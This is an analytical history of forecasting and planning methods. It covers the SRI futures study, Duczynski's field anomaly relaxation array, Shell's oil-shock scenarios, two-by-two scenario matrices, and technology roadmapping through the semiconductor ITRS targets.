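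Cambell and colleagues report that the study found some fifty highly plausible future histories, of which "only a handful were by usual standards at all desirable". Fosbrook puts the number of plausible futures at over forty. The SRI group blamed the shortage of desirable futures on the interlocking problems of population growth, resource depletion and pollution, and concluded that reaching one would probably require fundamental changes in industrial culture.

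The fifty histories were not equally likely, so we cannot conclude that a good future had only about a one in ten chance. The number of bad futures also depends on how finely planners divide the factors. If they split "depression" into mild, severe and prolonged, they will count more bad futures without learning anything new about the world.

The conclusion was close to what Harman had believed before the study began, though Cambell and colleagues call it surprising. They also note that other studies, including *The Limits to Growth* (1972), soon reached similar conclusions by other methods. This agreement gives the conclusion some support, but the research groups shared many of the same worries about population and resources.

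The Office of Education found the results hard to use. In 1972, it redirected its research centres to more immediate questions, such as the education of disadvantaged children. Harman's group continued its long-range work at a new centre within SRI, with money from a private foundation.

### Duczynski's array for Australian special operations

Duczynski's study for Australia's special operations headquarters, published in 2000, includes the array, all the pair judgements and the resulting clusters, so an outsider can check most of the work.

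Duczynski changed the first step. Few people can write a bold essay about the future, and the headquarters needed its more conservative thinkers to take part. The group instead listed over 60 drivers that the organisation could not influence, then sorted related ones together until seven remained. These became the sectors of the array, given here with the factors in shortened wording:

| Sector | Factors, numbered from 1 |
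|---|---|
| P: Political will | bold; cautious; extremely reluctant; paralysed |
| R: Regional stability | cohesion; generally stable; localised unrest; widespread unrest; anarchy |
| E: Australia's economy relative to the region | superior; at parity; inferior |
| D: Domestic stability | cohesion; generally stable; localised unrest; widespread unrest; anarchy |
| I: Conflict elsewhere in the world | minor conflicts; regional conflicts; major wars; mass destruction |
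| C: Condition of the environment | improving; manageable; continuing degradation; catastrophe |
| T: Technology | overwhelming change; continuing change; no further development |

The 28 factors give 14,400 possible configurations and 334 pairs of factors from different sectors. The group answered "no" to 81 of the pairs and "yes/no" to five. This left 403 configurations, or 2.8% of the total. Duczynski remarks that this was a much weaker reduction than Rhyne had led users to expect. Rhyne's figure would have left only about 14.

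The smaller array does not explain the difference, because each configuration still contains 21 pairs. Nor does the share of pairs the group rejected, which was 24 per cent, not far below the 28 per cent that would match Rhyne's figure if exclusions were random. At 24 per cent, the formula predicts about 42 survivors, but Duczynski's total is nearly ten times that, which suggests that the exclusions overlapped heavily. If Rhyne's exclusions overlapped as much, he must have struck out considerably more than 28 per cent of pairs.

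In the printed judgements, nobody objected to any pair involving continuing environmental degradation (C3) or bold political will (P1). An improving environment (C1) fared worst. The group ruled it out alongside four of the five domestic states and answered "yes/no" for the fifth, domestic cohesion. None of the final clusters includes an improving environment, so the group must have settled on "no", removing the last futures in which the environment gets better. Few people would call those futures impossible, even if they thought them unlikely in 2000.

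Some of the group's other judgements are hard to explain. For example, it decided that Australians could be cohesive during mass destruction but not during major wars elsewhere in the world.

The printed table also does not give exactly 403 survivors. Applied literally, it leaves 349 configurations if all five doubtful pairs are ruled out, and 379 if they are all allowed. In both cases, more than three-quarters of the survivors include continuing environmental degradation, compared with a quarter of the original array. Misprints or a counting error may explain the difference, which is too small to change the comparison with Rhyne. Planners should publish their pair judgements, because nobody could have found this discrepancy from the totals alone.

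### The clusters and the tree

Rhyne's next step would have been to judge each of the 403 remaining configurations as a whole world. Duczynski describes no such check, and instead grouped similar configurations into 46 clusters. Even if the check had removed half of the 403, as Rhyne expected, about 200 would have remained, which is still a large number to arrange on a wall. Clustering made the number more manageable, although Duczynski acknowledged a "significant risk of diluting the purity of the exercise".

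Two configurations had the same underlying theme if they differed by one factor up or down in no more than three sectors. Not all the printed clusters fit this rule. Cluster 17, an important one on the tree, has the code P1-2 R2 E2-3 D1-2 I1 C2-3 T1-2. It spans two factors in each of five sectors, so it can describe 32 configurations. These include both an Australia with a bold government, a competitive economy and a manageable environment, and one with a cautious government, a declining economy and a worsening environment.

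The rule also treats every step between neighbouring factors as equal, so moving from domestic cohesion to general stability counts the same as moving from major wars to mass destruction. Cluster 12 puts major wars and mass destruction together, although a special operations force would need very different plans for each. Clustering therefore removed some distinctions the group had made when it built the array.

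To make the tree, the participants wrote the clusters on sticky notes, as Coyle had recommended, and moved them around on a wall until they agreed on which could follow which. The published version is a simplified diagram with six boxes.

Duczynski explains one transition in detail, from cluster 17 to cluster 6. The environment declines to catastrophe and the economy weakens, perhaps because of continued forest burning in Malaysia and Indonesia. But the codes also show the region moving from "generally stable" to "cohesion". Duczynski does not explain why neighbouring countries would grow closer during an environmental disaster that began in two of them. They might unite to fight the fires, but the tree is incomplete without a reason for the cohesion as well as the decline.

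Cluster 6 also combines environmental catastrophe with domestic cohesion, a pair that the printed table rules out. Several other clusters include the same pair, so the table may contain a misprint. If the table is right, the group placed on the tree a future it had already rejected.

### Eight worlds and an Ebola outbreak

The study ended with eight named worlds and 20 narratives. The worlds range from "Utopia", a world of peace and harmony, to "WWIII", in which everybody is fighting. In "Home Brew", domestic strife dominates Australia, and in "Trouble Elsewhere", Australia and its region are fine but other parts of the world are not.

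Duczynski placed these worlds in a cube with axes for domestic, regional and international stability, and the eight worlds correspond closely to its eight corners. "Utopia" has high stability on all three axes, "WWIII" has low stability on all three, and "Home Brew" is low only on the domestic one. Choosing those three drivers and giving each a high and a low value would produce much the same list. The other four sectors (political will, the economy, the environment and technology) have little or no part in defining the worlds. Most of the work on 14,400 configurations therefore did not affect which worlds the study named, although the discussions may have helped the group decide which three drivers mattered most.

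Duczynski prints only one narrative in full, "Ebola Outbreak", set between February 2003 and January 2004. A rebellion in Africa draws in neighbouring armies, one of which destroys forests with chemicals and fire. Refugees and gorillas flee. Several Western countries and India take in refugees, and zoos around the world take in gorillas. Illness then spreads in the refugee camps and host countries. The World Health Organization identifies it as Ebola, and police and soldiers struggle to enforce quarantines from Florida to southern India. By the end, some patients have begun to recover.

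The narrative contains no reference to a configuration, cluster or path on the tree. A reader who tries to code it can match the African war to "regional conflicts" and the destroyed forests to "continuing degradation". The other five sectors are harder to code. The story does not mention Australia, so it gives no information about the country's political will, economy or domestic stability, and it does not describe Australia's region or the general pace of technological change. Hundreds of the original 14,400 configurations would fit it equally well.

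The array's seven sectors also have no factor for disease, though somebody may have listed epidemics among the 60 drivers. The outbreak, the gorillas, the quarantines and the dates all came from the writers. At most, the array supplied a background of war and environmental damage, which a writer could easily have thought of without it.

Duczynski accepts that "any number of fanciful stories" could have served, and says their value lies in helping people develop responses. That is a reasonable defence of the story as a training exercise, since a special operations headquarters could learn a good deal by working out how to enforce a quarantine among panicking crowds. But the exercise would be just as useful if a novelist had written the story, so its success would not be evidence for FAR.

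A stricter procedure would have started each narrative from a particular path on the tree and explained every change of factor along it. The writers would then have had to say what was happening in Australia and its region during the outbreak. They would also have noticed that they had no sector in which to record an epidemic, and could have added one for health.

Rhyne warned in 1981 that the payoff from such projections "usually dribbles away" unless people plan solid uses for them from the start. Duczynski had a use in mind, as part of a larger study of how the organisation should change, and judged FAR a useful and disciplined way to craft futures. But the paper gives no example of a decision the headquarters made differently as a result.

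## Shell's scenarios and the two-by-two matrix, 1967 to the 1990s

The planners at Royal Dutch Shell wrote only a few stories, intended to change managers' decisions, whereas Rhyne tried to consider every combination of factors. Shell's work in the early 1970s, under the French economist Pierre Wack, became the model for intuitive logics, the narrative school of scenario planning. Admirers often credit the planners with foreseeing the oil shock of October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel and the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

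### From six-year forecasts to scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a forecasting system covering the whole business from the oil well to the filling station. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled that it looked six years ahead and that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Shell's biggest projects took too long for a six-year plan to be much use. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), two former Shell employees, write in their history *Living in the Futures* that in 1965 the company also gave Ted Newland a cubicle on the 18th floor of its London headquarters and told him to think about the future.

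In 1967, Newland and Wack took part in a Hudson Institute exercise on the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a study of Shell's scenario archives, describes the two worlds that Shell took from the exercise. In "Belle Epoque", growth continues and multinational companies dominate world trade. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", producing countries restrict supply, governments intervene everywhere, and the oil companies decline as the coal companies had before them. Shell's planners concluded that politics might come to control how much oil reached the market.

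Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. Wack, who worked for Shell's French company, crossed two uncertainties: whether France would open its protected oil market, and whether natural gas would be plentiful. The four scenarios were little help because they suggested obvious strategies that conflicted with one another.

Wack moved to London in 1971, where the team's first set also had four scenarios. They covered a wide range of taxes, growth rates and competing fuels, and each was internally consistent, but Shell's directors could not see what to do with them. The directors regularly staked millions of dollars on drilling without knowing whether they would find oil. Wack decided that they could do this because geology helped them judge the odds of a well, while the scenarios gave them no way to judge the uncertainties they described.

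### Predetermined elements and true uncertainties

Wack's solution was to work out how much of the future was already settled. He used the term "predetermined elements" for events that had already happened, or almost certainly would, but whose consequences had not yet appeared. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that.

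The team looked for predetermined elements in the oil market by asking what each producing country would want. Iran could spend all the money it earned, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Inflation would erode any surplus it banked, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground, where it would hold its value. Indonesia needed the money but had limited reserves. Wack found that no exporter had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend ample revenue. Meanwhile, American, European and Japanese imports were growing faster every year.

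The team concluded that demand would exceed what the producers would choose to sell. It treated the disruption as predetermined, but considered its date, the size of the price rise and governments' reactions uncertain.

Wack dismissed scenarios that only bracket a forecast, such as one with oil at $20 a barrel in 1995 and another with oil at $40. Managers already knew the price was uncertain, and such scenarios did not explain what would move it. He wanted scenarios to change what he called the manager's "microcosm", the mental model of the world behind every decision. Shell's managers assumed that demand would keep growing and that the company could always find more oil to meet it.

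This technique is weak because calling something predetermined amounts to forecasting it. Floodwater moves down a river at a known speed, but a government can change its mind about how much oil to sell. If planners wrongly treat an element as settled, the mistake will be in every scenario, however varied the scenarios are.

### The 1972 scenarios and the three miracles

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies were interrupted just as the oil companies' Tehran price agreement with producers came up for renegotiation in 1975. In one version private companies dealt with the shortage, in another governments did, and in the third nobody did and an energy crisis followed.

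The B family showed what would have to happen for Shell to avoid the disruption. One scenario needed about ten years of low economic growth. Another assumed that the world would somehow muddle through, which Wack admitted he could not justify rationally. The third needed "three miracles":

- Shell and its competitors would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each province. With just three independent provinces, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.
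- The producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even when they could not use the money.
- No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to cope with it.

A manager who expected business as usual now had to explain which miracles they were counting on. This was an effective way to argue, but it means that Wack wrote some of the scenarios for his audience to reject and did not consider them plausible.

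By Wack's account, the team dropped the B family in 1973 and made the disruption its surprise-free scenario. It added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The team was now forecasting that the disruption would happen, though without giving a date or a price.

Wack called the turbulence ahead "the Rapids" and dated the name to these 1973 scenarios. Michael Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, disagrees in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He credits the term to a colleague, Gareth Price, and says it entered the scenario books in October 1974, a year after the shock. A river diagram that Turnbull (2022) reproduces in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* also comes from the October 1974 book. Wack may have used the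 image earlier in talks, but any claim that Shell foresaw the shock has to be based on documents written before October 1973.

### How closely the scenarios matched the oil shock

Those documents did describe an oil crisis. Jefferson reports that all three A scenarios in the January 1973 scenario book included sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980. The errors were fairly small for a set of scenarios. The real crisis came about two years earlier than the planners had assumed, and a war set it off rather than a negotiation.

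The price is a bigger problem. The highest in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel. *The man who saw the future*, the journalist Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in *strategy+business*, puts the actual price at $13 by 1975. Kleiner also writes that Shell's planners were warning of prices up to $10 in 1972 and early 1973. Both the $6.15 and the $10 could be right if the planners gave higher figures in conversation than in the book. Jefferson recalls privately guessing $10 to $12 when Shell's chairman, David Barran, asked about prices after the Tehran agreement. But Jefferson published that recollection about fifty years later, so the January 1973 book is better evidence.

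Even $6.15 was far above the range in a January 1971 Shell study, which used subjective probabilities and went no higher than $2.75 by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985. Scenario work probably helped the planners widen that range, but prices had also begun to rise by then.

Others also saw the crisis coming. Turnbull found that BP gave the British government a similar warning and that other companies warned other governments. Heath's Central Policy Review Staff, a government think tank that employed several people from Shell, wrote its own scenarios in May 1973 with oil at $3.75, $6 and $9. The Treasury and the trade department, however, expected prices to fall. Shell's planners were therefore ahead of much of the British government but not clearly ahead of their competitors. Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving member of the scenario team, wrote that they had "no solid examples"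 of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies.

The stronger claim persists partly because a few people have repeated it often. Fosbrook points out that the first published accounts by Shell staff, in 1979 and 1980, describe the scenarios without mentioning Wack. Business journalists later portrayed him as a visionary. Kleiner did much to create that picture and also ghostwrote books by two other former Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus, so these accounts do not independently confirm one another. Shell's head of scenarios has since told EarthSky that the method helped the company understand the price problems of the 1970s in advance, and Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* makes the claim in its title.

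### What Shell's managers did

The directors liked the September 1972 presentation and extended scenario planning to the larger operating companies. Yet over the following months, Wack wrote, "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for the A scenarios. He had reason to exaggerate his success, so this admission is probably reliable. He added that the events of October 1973 soon convinced the rest, but by then the crisis was obvious.

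Turnbull argues from Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Shell put money into uranium enrichment, nuclear reprocessing, South African coal and the mining group Billiton. However, this diversification began in 1967, the year Newland first warned of a crisis and four years before Wack came to London. Any credit due to futures work therefore belongs mostly to Newland's early study.

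Jefferson remembers the scenarios mainly as a way to stop bad investments. In 1975 Shell's chemicals planners were considering a major expansion because orders had picked up. Jefferson persuaded them that customers were only refilling their stocks. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk the company's refining planners out of another expansion. Both are good examples of scenario work changing a decision, though Jefferson is describing his own successes.

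Shell also used its scenarios to influence governments. In October 1971 Barran warned the British prime minister, Edward Heath, about a coming energy crisis. In a May 1973 report, Shell urged oil-importing countries to waste less energy, so that producers would see that their customers had other options. Turnbull explains that Shell wanted people to buy less oil because it feared that desperate governments would take over the industry. Andersson sees persuasion as the scenarios' main purpose. She argues that from 1967 on they contrasted a harmonious world of free markets with one of decline under state control. On that reading, the planners chose futures partly to persuade, and the scenarios may not be a neutral survey of what could happen.

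Shell missed or ignored several later warnings. In March 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall. Only one member of the scenario team supported him, and Wack and Newland, whom he calls "incorrigible optimists", took too little notice of the danger. The scenario book of June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Kleiner nevertheless says scenario planning had alerted Shell's directors to the 1979 price shock that followed the Iranian revolution. One mention hardly justifies that claim if most of the planners did not believe the warning.

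Wilkinson and Kupers report that in the 1980s top management largely ignored scenarios about global growth and shifts in power. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, responded by interviewing Shell's leaders at length to find out what worried them. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each.

Those interviews did not prevent the Brent Spar affair. In 1979 Shell's planners had written a paper on public opposition to large industrial projects, which advised the company to involve people early and called public participation "irreversible". In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, in the North Sea, and seriously damaged its reputation. Kleiner lists this among the harms that Shell might have avoided by heeding its own scenarios.

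### Whether Shell made money from its scenarios

Kleiner writes that the energy crisis scenarios helped Shell prosper more than its rivals. *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry for its weak finances in the late 1960s, but Shell later became one of the two leaders, with Exxon. According to the introduction to Wack's article, other companies stockpiled oil in 1981, after war had broken out between Iran and Iraq, while Shell sold its surplus before a glut developed and prices collapsed.

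Neither account shows how much of the gain came from scenarios. Exxon did equally well without Wack's team. Shell was already more decentralised than its rivals before Wack's scenarios appeared, which may have helped it react quickly. It had also discovered the large Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. Turnbull suggests that diversification helped pay for the exploration methods used to find Brent, but Shell found the field jointly with Esso, part of Exxon.

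One of the 1971 scenarios gave coal and nuclear energy a much larger share of the market, and Jefferson says that this thinking led Shell to make an expensive purchase in 1973, half of the reactor company General Atomic. Shell concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and sold its share back in 1981. Fosbrook questions the link between scenarios and Shell's financial success. Wilkinson and Kupers, who are more sympathetic, believe that scenarios written for a particular project or country created value directly, while the famous global ones did so "only indirectly".

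### How to build a two-by-two matrix

Wilkinson and Kupers say that the two-by-two matrix, the method most people now associate with Shell, was "never core" to the company's practice, although Wack had tried one in France. Shell's early sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the team usually wrote two. Peter Schwartz, who ran the team in the early 1980s, later promoted the matrix at Global Business Network, a consultancy. The matrix is the smallest kind of array, but Schwartz had previously worked at SRI in Willis Harman's group, which had hired Rhyne and used one of the largest.

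The procedure usually goes as follows:

1. Choose a question and a date.
2. List the drivers that could affect the answer.
3. Set aside the drivers whose course is fairly certain, and rank the rest by their importance and uncertainty.
4. Choose two that rank high on both and do not depend on each other.
5. Give each driver two opposite states and cross them to make four cells.
6. Write a story for each cell that explains how the world got there, including the drivers whose course is fairly certain.
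7. Test current plans against all four stories.

Suppose a city bus company wants to plan for 2045. Its managers score five drivers from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores:

| Driver | Importance | Uncertainty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of driverless taxis | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| How often people travel to an office | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| City policy on private cars | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Price of electricity | 3 | 4 | 12 |
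| Ageing of the population | 4 | 1 | 4 |

They choose the first two, and put an older population into every story:

| | Offices full | Offices mostly empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless taxis cheap** | Taxis clog the rush hour, and buses are faster only where they have their own lanes | Journeys scatter across the city, and the company runs a few small vehicles on request |
| **Driverless taxis expensive** | Buses are crowded, and the company struggles to hire drivers | Half-empty buses carry mostly older people and depend on subsidy |

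A plan to buy 200 large buses looks sensible in the bottom-left story and risky in the others. The managers might lease some of them instead.

Including a bad outcome in a set of scenarios does not make anyone prepare for it. Kleiner once helped an internet company develop four scenarios during the dot-com boom. Three were very optimistic, and in the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. The company largely ignored Gruel and built up no cash reserves. Investors did stop, and the company went out of business.

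### What a two-by-two matrix leaves out

A two-by-two matrix is the smallest possible morphological array, with two sectors of two factors each. This gives only four pairs of factors, so planners can check them all in a few minutes. Each incompatible pair removes one of the four scenarios, so the two drivers have to be independent.

The bus company had four uncertain driving forces. With two possible states each, they make 2⁴, or 16, configurations, so each of the matrix's four cells covers four configurations. The writers describe one per cell and leave out the other three. If they put a ban on private cars into the story with full offices and expensive taxis, readers may assume that a ban goes only with those conditions. But the city could ban cars in any of the four cells, and the ban might matter more to the company than either of the forces chosen for the matrix. With ten uncertain forces,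 there would be 1,024 configurations, and each cell would cover 256.

The choice of axes therefore strongly affects the scenarios, and the group makes it before exploring any combinations. Four drivers allow six different matrices, and ten allow 45. A driver that the group underrates may disappear from the scenarios, whereas in a larger array it would remain as a sector. Limiting each driver to two states also leaves out everything between the extremes.

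Wack's French matrix, for example, had France's oil rules and the supply of gas as its axes, and neither covered what the oil-producing countries might do. Someone using it in 1974 could have placed France in one of the four cells without mentioning the oil shock. Wack's later work came closer to what happened because his team studied the producers one by one, which took far longer than drawing a matrix.

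A group can build a matrix in a few days, and managers can remember four named stories much more easily than 403 coded configurations. Good writers can also bring other drivers into the stories. But Napier Collyns, a member of Wack's team, complained to other guests at Shell's thirtieth-anniversary event in 2002 that years of research had given way to short workshops, after which people returned to business as usual.

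### How widely planners use the method now

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call intuitive logics "the standard scenario method". Older figures also suggest that Shell's influence was wide. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an American government report from about 2003 that estimated that 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed were based on or derived from Shell's process. They also cite a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 65 per cent of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011. These figures do not show how common the two-by-two matrix is, because many intuitive logics exercises do not use one and none of the sources gives a separate count.

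Managers whose organisations use scenarios do not always rely on the results. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated them as a "box-ticking" exercise for their public reports. Only some of the companies could point to a definite change in their investments, business models or handling of risk. Chermack and colleagues also describe how a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios that allowed for the growth of commercial spaceflight. Senior staff rejected them at a retreat in 2006 and wrote their own, which kept the centre's traditional role. Over the following years, the centre nevertheless took up one of the rejected ideas and began to act as a link between NASA, private companies and foreign partners.

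## Technology roadmapping, from Motorola to the semiconductor industry, 1987 to 2026

*Collaborative technology roadmapping* (Phaal, Farrukh and Probert, 2004) describes a technology roadmap, in its most general form, as a time-based chart with several layers that links technology and products to market needs. Shell's planners wrote several scenarios, whereas people who draw a roadmap usually choose one future they want, set dates for reaching it, and mark the required steps that nobody yet knows how to do.

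Most roadmaps are therefore normative, but their target dates are specific enough for outsiders to check whether they were met, which is unusual in long-range planning. The best test comes from the semiconductor industry, which has published detailed targets since the early 1990s.

### Motorola's roadmaps

Engineers drew roadmaps long before anyone published a method. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, a history of the practice, found a NASA chart from 1963 that its makers called "a coarse roadmap of space missions". Willyard and McClees published the first journal article on roadmapping in 1987, describing work that Motorola, the American electronics company, had been doing since the mid-1970s.

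Motorola used two kinds of roadmap. An emerging technology roadmap followed a single technology, forecast its progress, and compared Motorola's abilities with those of its competitors, both at the time and in the future. A product technology roadmap was a set of documents about a whole product line. It had eight parts:

1. a description of the business and its market
2. a technology forecast
3. a technology roadmap matrix
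4. quality considerations
5. the allocation of engineers and money
6. the patent portfolio
7. product descriptions and status reports
8. a minority report

The matrix was a single chart that plotted planned products, their features and the technologies they would need against a timeline. Willyard and McClees's example, for car radios, looked ten years ahead. A plan with only one path has no place for a dissenting view, so the minority report was used to tell senior managers about a promising product or process that had not won general support and might otherwise "slip through the cracks".

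Willyard and McClees thought the discipline of making a roadmap was more valuable than the finished document, and many later writers agree. They may be right, but this view also lets supporters call a roadmap a success whether or not its dates prove accurate. Evidence of financial benefit is thin. In 2004 two authors writing about Motorola's system reported that roadmaps had saved the company hundreds of millions of dollars and earned it more than half a billion. The second figure came from the company's own roadmapping models and doesn't show what Motorola would have earned without roadmaps.

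### The layered chart

The chart that most planners now use came largely from Philips, the Dutch electronics company. In 1997 Pieter Groenveld described how its planners put markets, products and technologies on one chart so that they could consider what customers wanted alongside what engineers could offer. Kerr and Phaal summarise the three layers as why (the market), what (the product) and how (the technology).

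In the same year, a working group of 27 companies from the European Industrial Research Management Association (EIRMA) extended the chart below technology, adding the skills and science that technology depends on and, below those, the money, people and equipment. The group did not consider a chart a roadmap unless it included time.

EIRMA also distinguished between working backward from a target, such as a product or a new legal requirement, as in backcasting, and working forward from a technology to see what it might make possible. It advised beginners to work backward, partly because people outside the research department find it hard to take an interest in work that starts with a technology.

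### From a product date to a research deadline

Phaal, Farrukh and Probert developed a quick way to start, called T-Plan, at the University of Cambridge. It brings together 8 to 12 people from across an organisation, according to IfM's *Technology roadmapping*, a guide from the university's Institute for Manufacturing. The standard version has four workshops:

1. In the market workshop, participants list what customers want and what outside pressures the business faces, and rank them.
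2. In the product workshop, they list possible features and score each by how well it would meet those needs.
3. In the technology workshop, they list ways of providing the best features and score these too.
4. In the charting workshop, they put the results on a timeline, draw the links between layers and mark the gaps.

Suppose a company wants to sell an electric delivery van that works at −30°C. Several northern cities plan to ban diesel vans from January 2033, so the company wants its van on sale by September 2032. Setting up the factory and getting the van certified will take 18 months. Designing the van around a particular battery will take another 18, and before choosing the battery the company wants to test it for two years. Working backward gives these dates:

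| Layer | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Cities ban diesel vans | January 2033 |
| Product | Van goes on sale | September 2032 |
| Product | Engineers finish the design | March 2031 |
| Technology | Company chooses the battery | September 2029 |
| Research | A battery cell works at −30°C in the laboratory | September 2027 |

If the researchers do not expect a working cell until March 2029, the roadmap has an 18-month gap. The company could license another firm's cell, add a heater to an ordinary battery, or delay the launch until March 2034. It can choose calmly now, whereas in 2031 it would already have paid for part of a factory.

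Even if the cell, the tests, the design and the factory each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being on time, the van has only a 41 per cent chance of meeting its date.

### The semiconductor roadmaps

Chip makers need roadmaps because no company can build a new generation of chips alone. One firm makes the machines that print patterns on silicon, others supply the chemicals, and others write the design software. All of them have to start years ahead, and a new printing machine is of little use without chemicals that work with it.

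The White House science office helped sponsor a 1991 workshop where 90 people met to plan the next decade of American chip technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association took over in 1992, and 178 people met for three days to plan five chip generations ahead. Gordon Moore was the association's technology chairman in 1991, according to *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021). Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, became the roadmap's basic assumption.

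The association issued national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) appeared in 1999. New editions followed every two years until 2015. The engineering society IEEE now runs a successor with a broader scope, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

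Each edition of the ITRS looked 15 years ahead. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), written by 839 volunteers, defined a year of production as the year in which two companies were each making 10,000 parts a month, so readers could check its dates. It coloured a target red if nobody knew how to manufacture it, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to assume that every target would be met.

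*Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the source note for a chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, lists ITRS targets for 2001 to 2016 as "data", alongside measured speeds from earlier years.

### Transistor density and clock frequency

The 2001 edition is a good test because its furthest targets were for 2016. Its targets for transistor density and clock frequency had very different outcomes. Transistor density is the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, in a given area. Clock frequency is the number of times a second that a processor can begin a new step. The clock targets appear in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a talk by the engineer who led the roadmap's design group.

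| Quantity | Figure for 2001 | Target for 2016 | Achieved by about 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 0.89 million | 28.5 million | 24.6 million |
| Clock frequency | 1.7 GHz | 28.8 GHz | 3 to 4 GHz |

The density achieved is that of NVIDIA's P100, a graphics chip. *Looking to the Future*, a press article on the last ITRS, reports that the chip has 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. Its density was 14 per cent below the target. The roadmap had density doubling every three years, so the shortfall amounts to a delay of about eight months over 15 years. The comparison is imperfect because the target was for microprocessors and custom chips, and graphics chips contain many repeated blocks that may be easier to pack tightly.

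The clock-speed target was seven to ten times too high, compared with the 3 to 4 GHz that Markov (2014) gives for actual processors in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. Markov also notes that the industry once expected processors to reach 10 GHz by the 45-nanometre generation. *Droplet-Based Microfluidic Thermal Management Methods for High Performance Electronic Devices*, a 2019 review of chip cooling, reports that the maximum clock rate had not changed since 2004.

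A guess in 2001 that chip clock frequency would stay at 1.7 GHz would have been wrong by a factor of about two, much closer than the roadmap's projection. A guess that density would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of 28.

The long-run trend is a harder benchmark for the density target. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, estimated that density had doubled about every 33 months since 1973. Extending that pace from the 2001 figure gives 39 million transistors per square millimetre by 2016, which is 59 per cent too high. The roadmap was more accurate, but simply extending the trend on a graph could have come fairly close.

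Burg and Ausubel's data are also evidence against the density target. The two found that Intel's progress had slowed since 2000, which they saw as a departure from the ITRS. One of their fitted curves levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, below the 2001 target of 14.3 million for 2013. However, their series ends in 2013, and three years later NVIDIA's chip far exceeded the curve's limit. Intel was probably behind the 2001 schedule for a time while other manufacturers stayed close to it.

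Other projections were less accurate. *Looking to the Future* reports that the first American roadmap expected silicon wafers up to 400 millimetres across by 2007, but manufacturers were still using 300-millimetre wafers in 2016. The 2001 edition suggested that chip makers might adopt new transistor designs such as the FinFET, in which the channel stands up like a fin, by about 2007. Intel's first processors with such transistors went on sale in 2012.

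Roadmaps could also be too cautious. The 1994 edition assumed that features would shrink by 30 per cent every three years. At that pace, an industry making 350-nanometre features in 1995 would have reached 130 nanometres in 2004. It got there in 2001, because each step took about two years.

### Why the density targets held up better

Until 2000 the roadmap projected that clock frequency would double with each generation of chips. Faster transistors multiplied the frequency by about 1.4. Breaking each calculation into smaller steps, so that less work had to fit into each clock cycle, multiplied it by about 1.4 again, for a total of roughly 2.

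By 2001 designers could not make the steps much smaller. The design group stopped assuming that the clock would double every generation, so its target of 28.8 GHz was already lower than doubling would have given. Reaching it still depended on transistors getting faster without overheating the chip.

The power that a chip uses in switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance it switches, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The 2001 targets raised the frequency 17-fold by 2016 and cut the voltage from 1.2 to 0.4 volts. The lower voltage divides the power by nine, so for the same capacitance the total would not quite double. If the voltage had stuck at 1 volt, the power would have risen nearly twelvefold.

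Voltage did stop falling, because transistors work reliably only if the supply voltage is well above the threshold at which they switch on, and lowering the threshold lets more current leak when they are off. The 2001 targets allowed leakage in fast transistors to rise a thousandfold by 2016. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the technical literature, describes a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi that had already explained the leakage problem and judged it manageable until 2004. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor that year because it would have needed awkward cooling.

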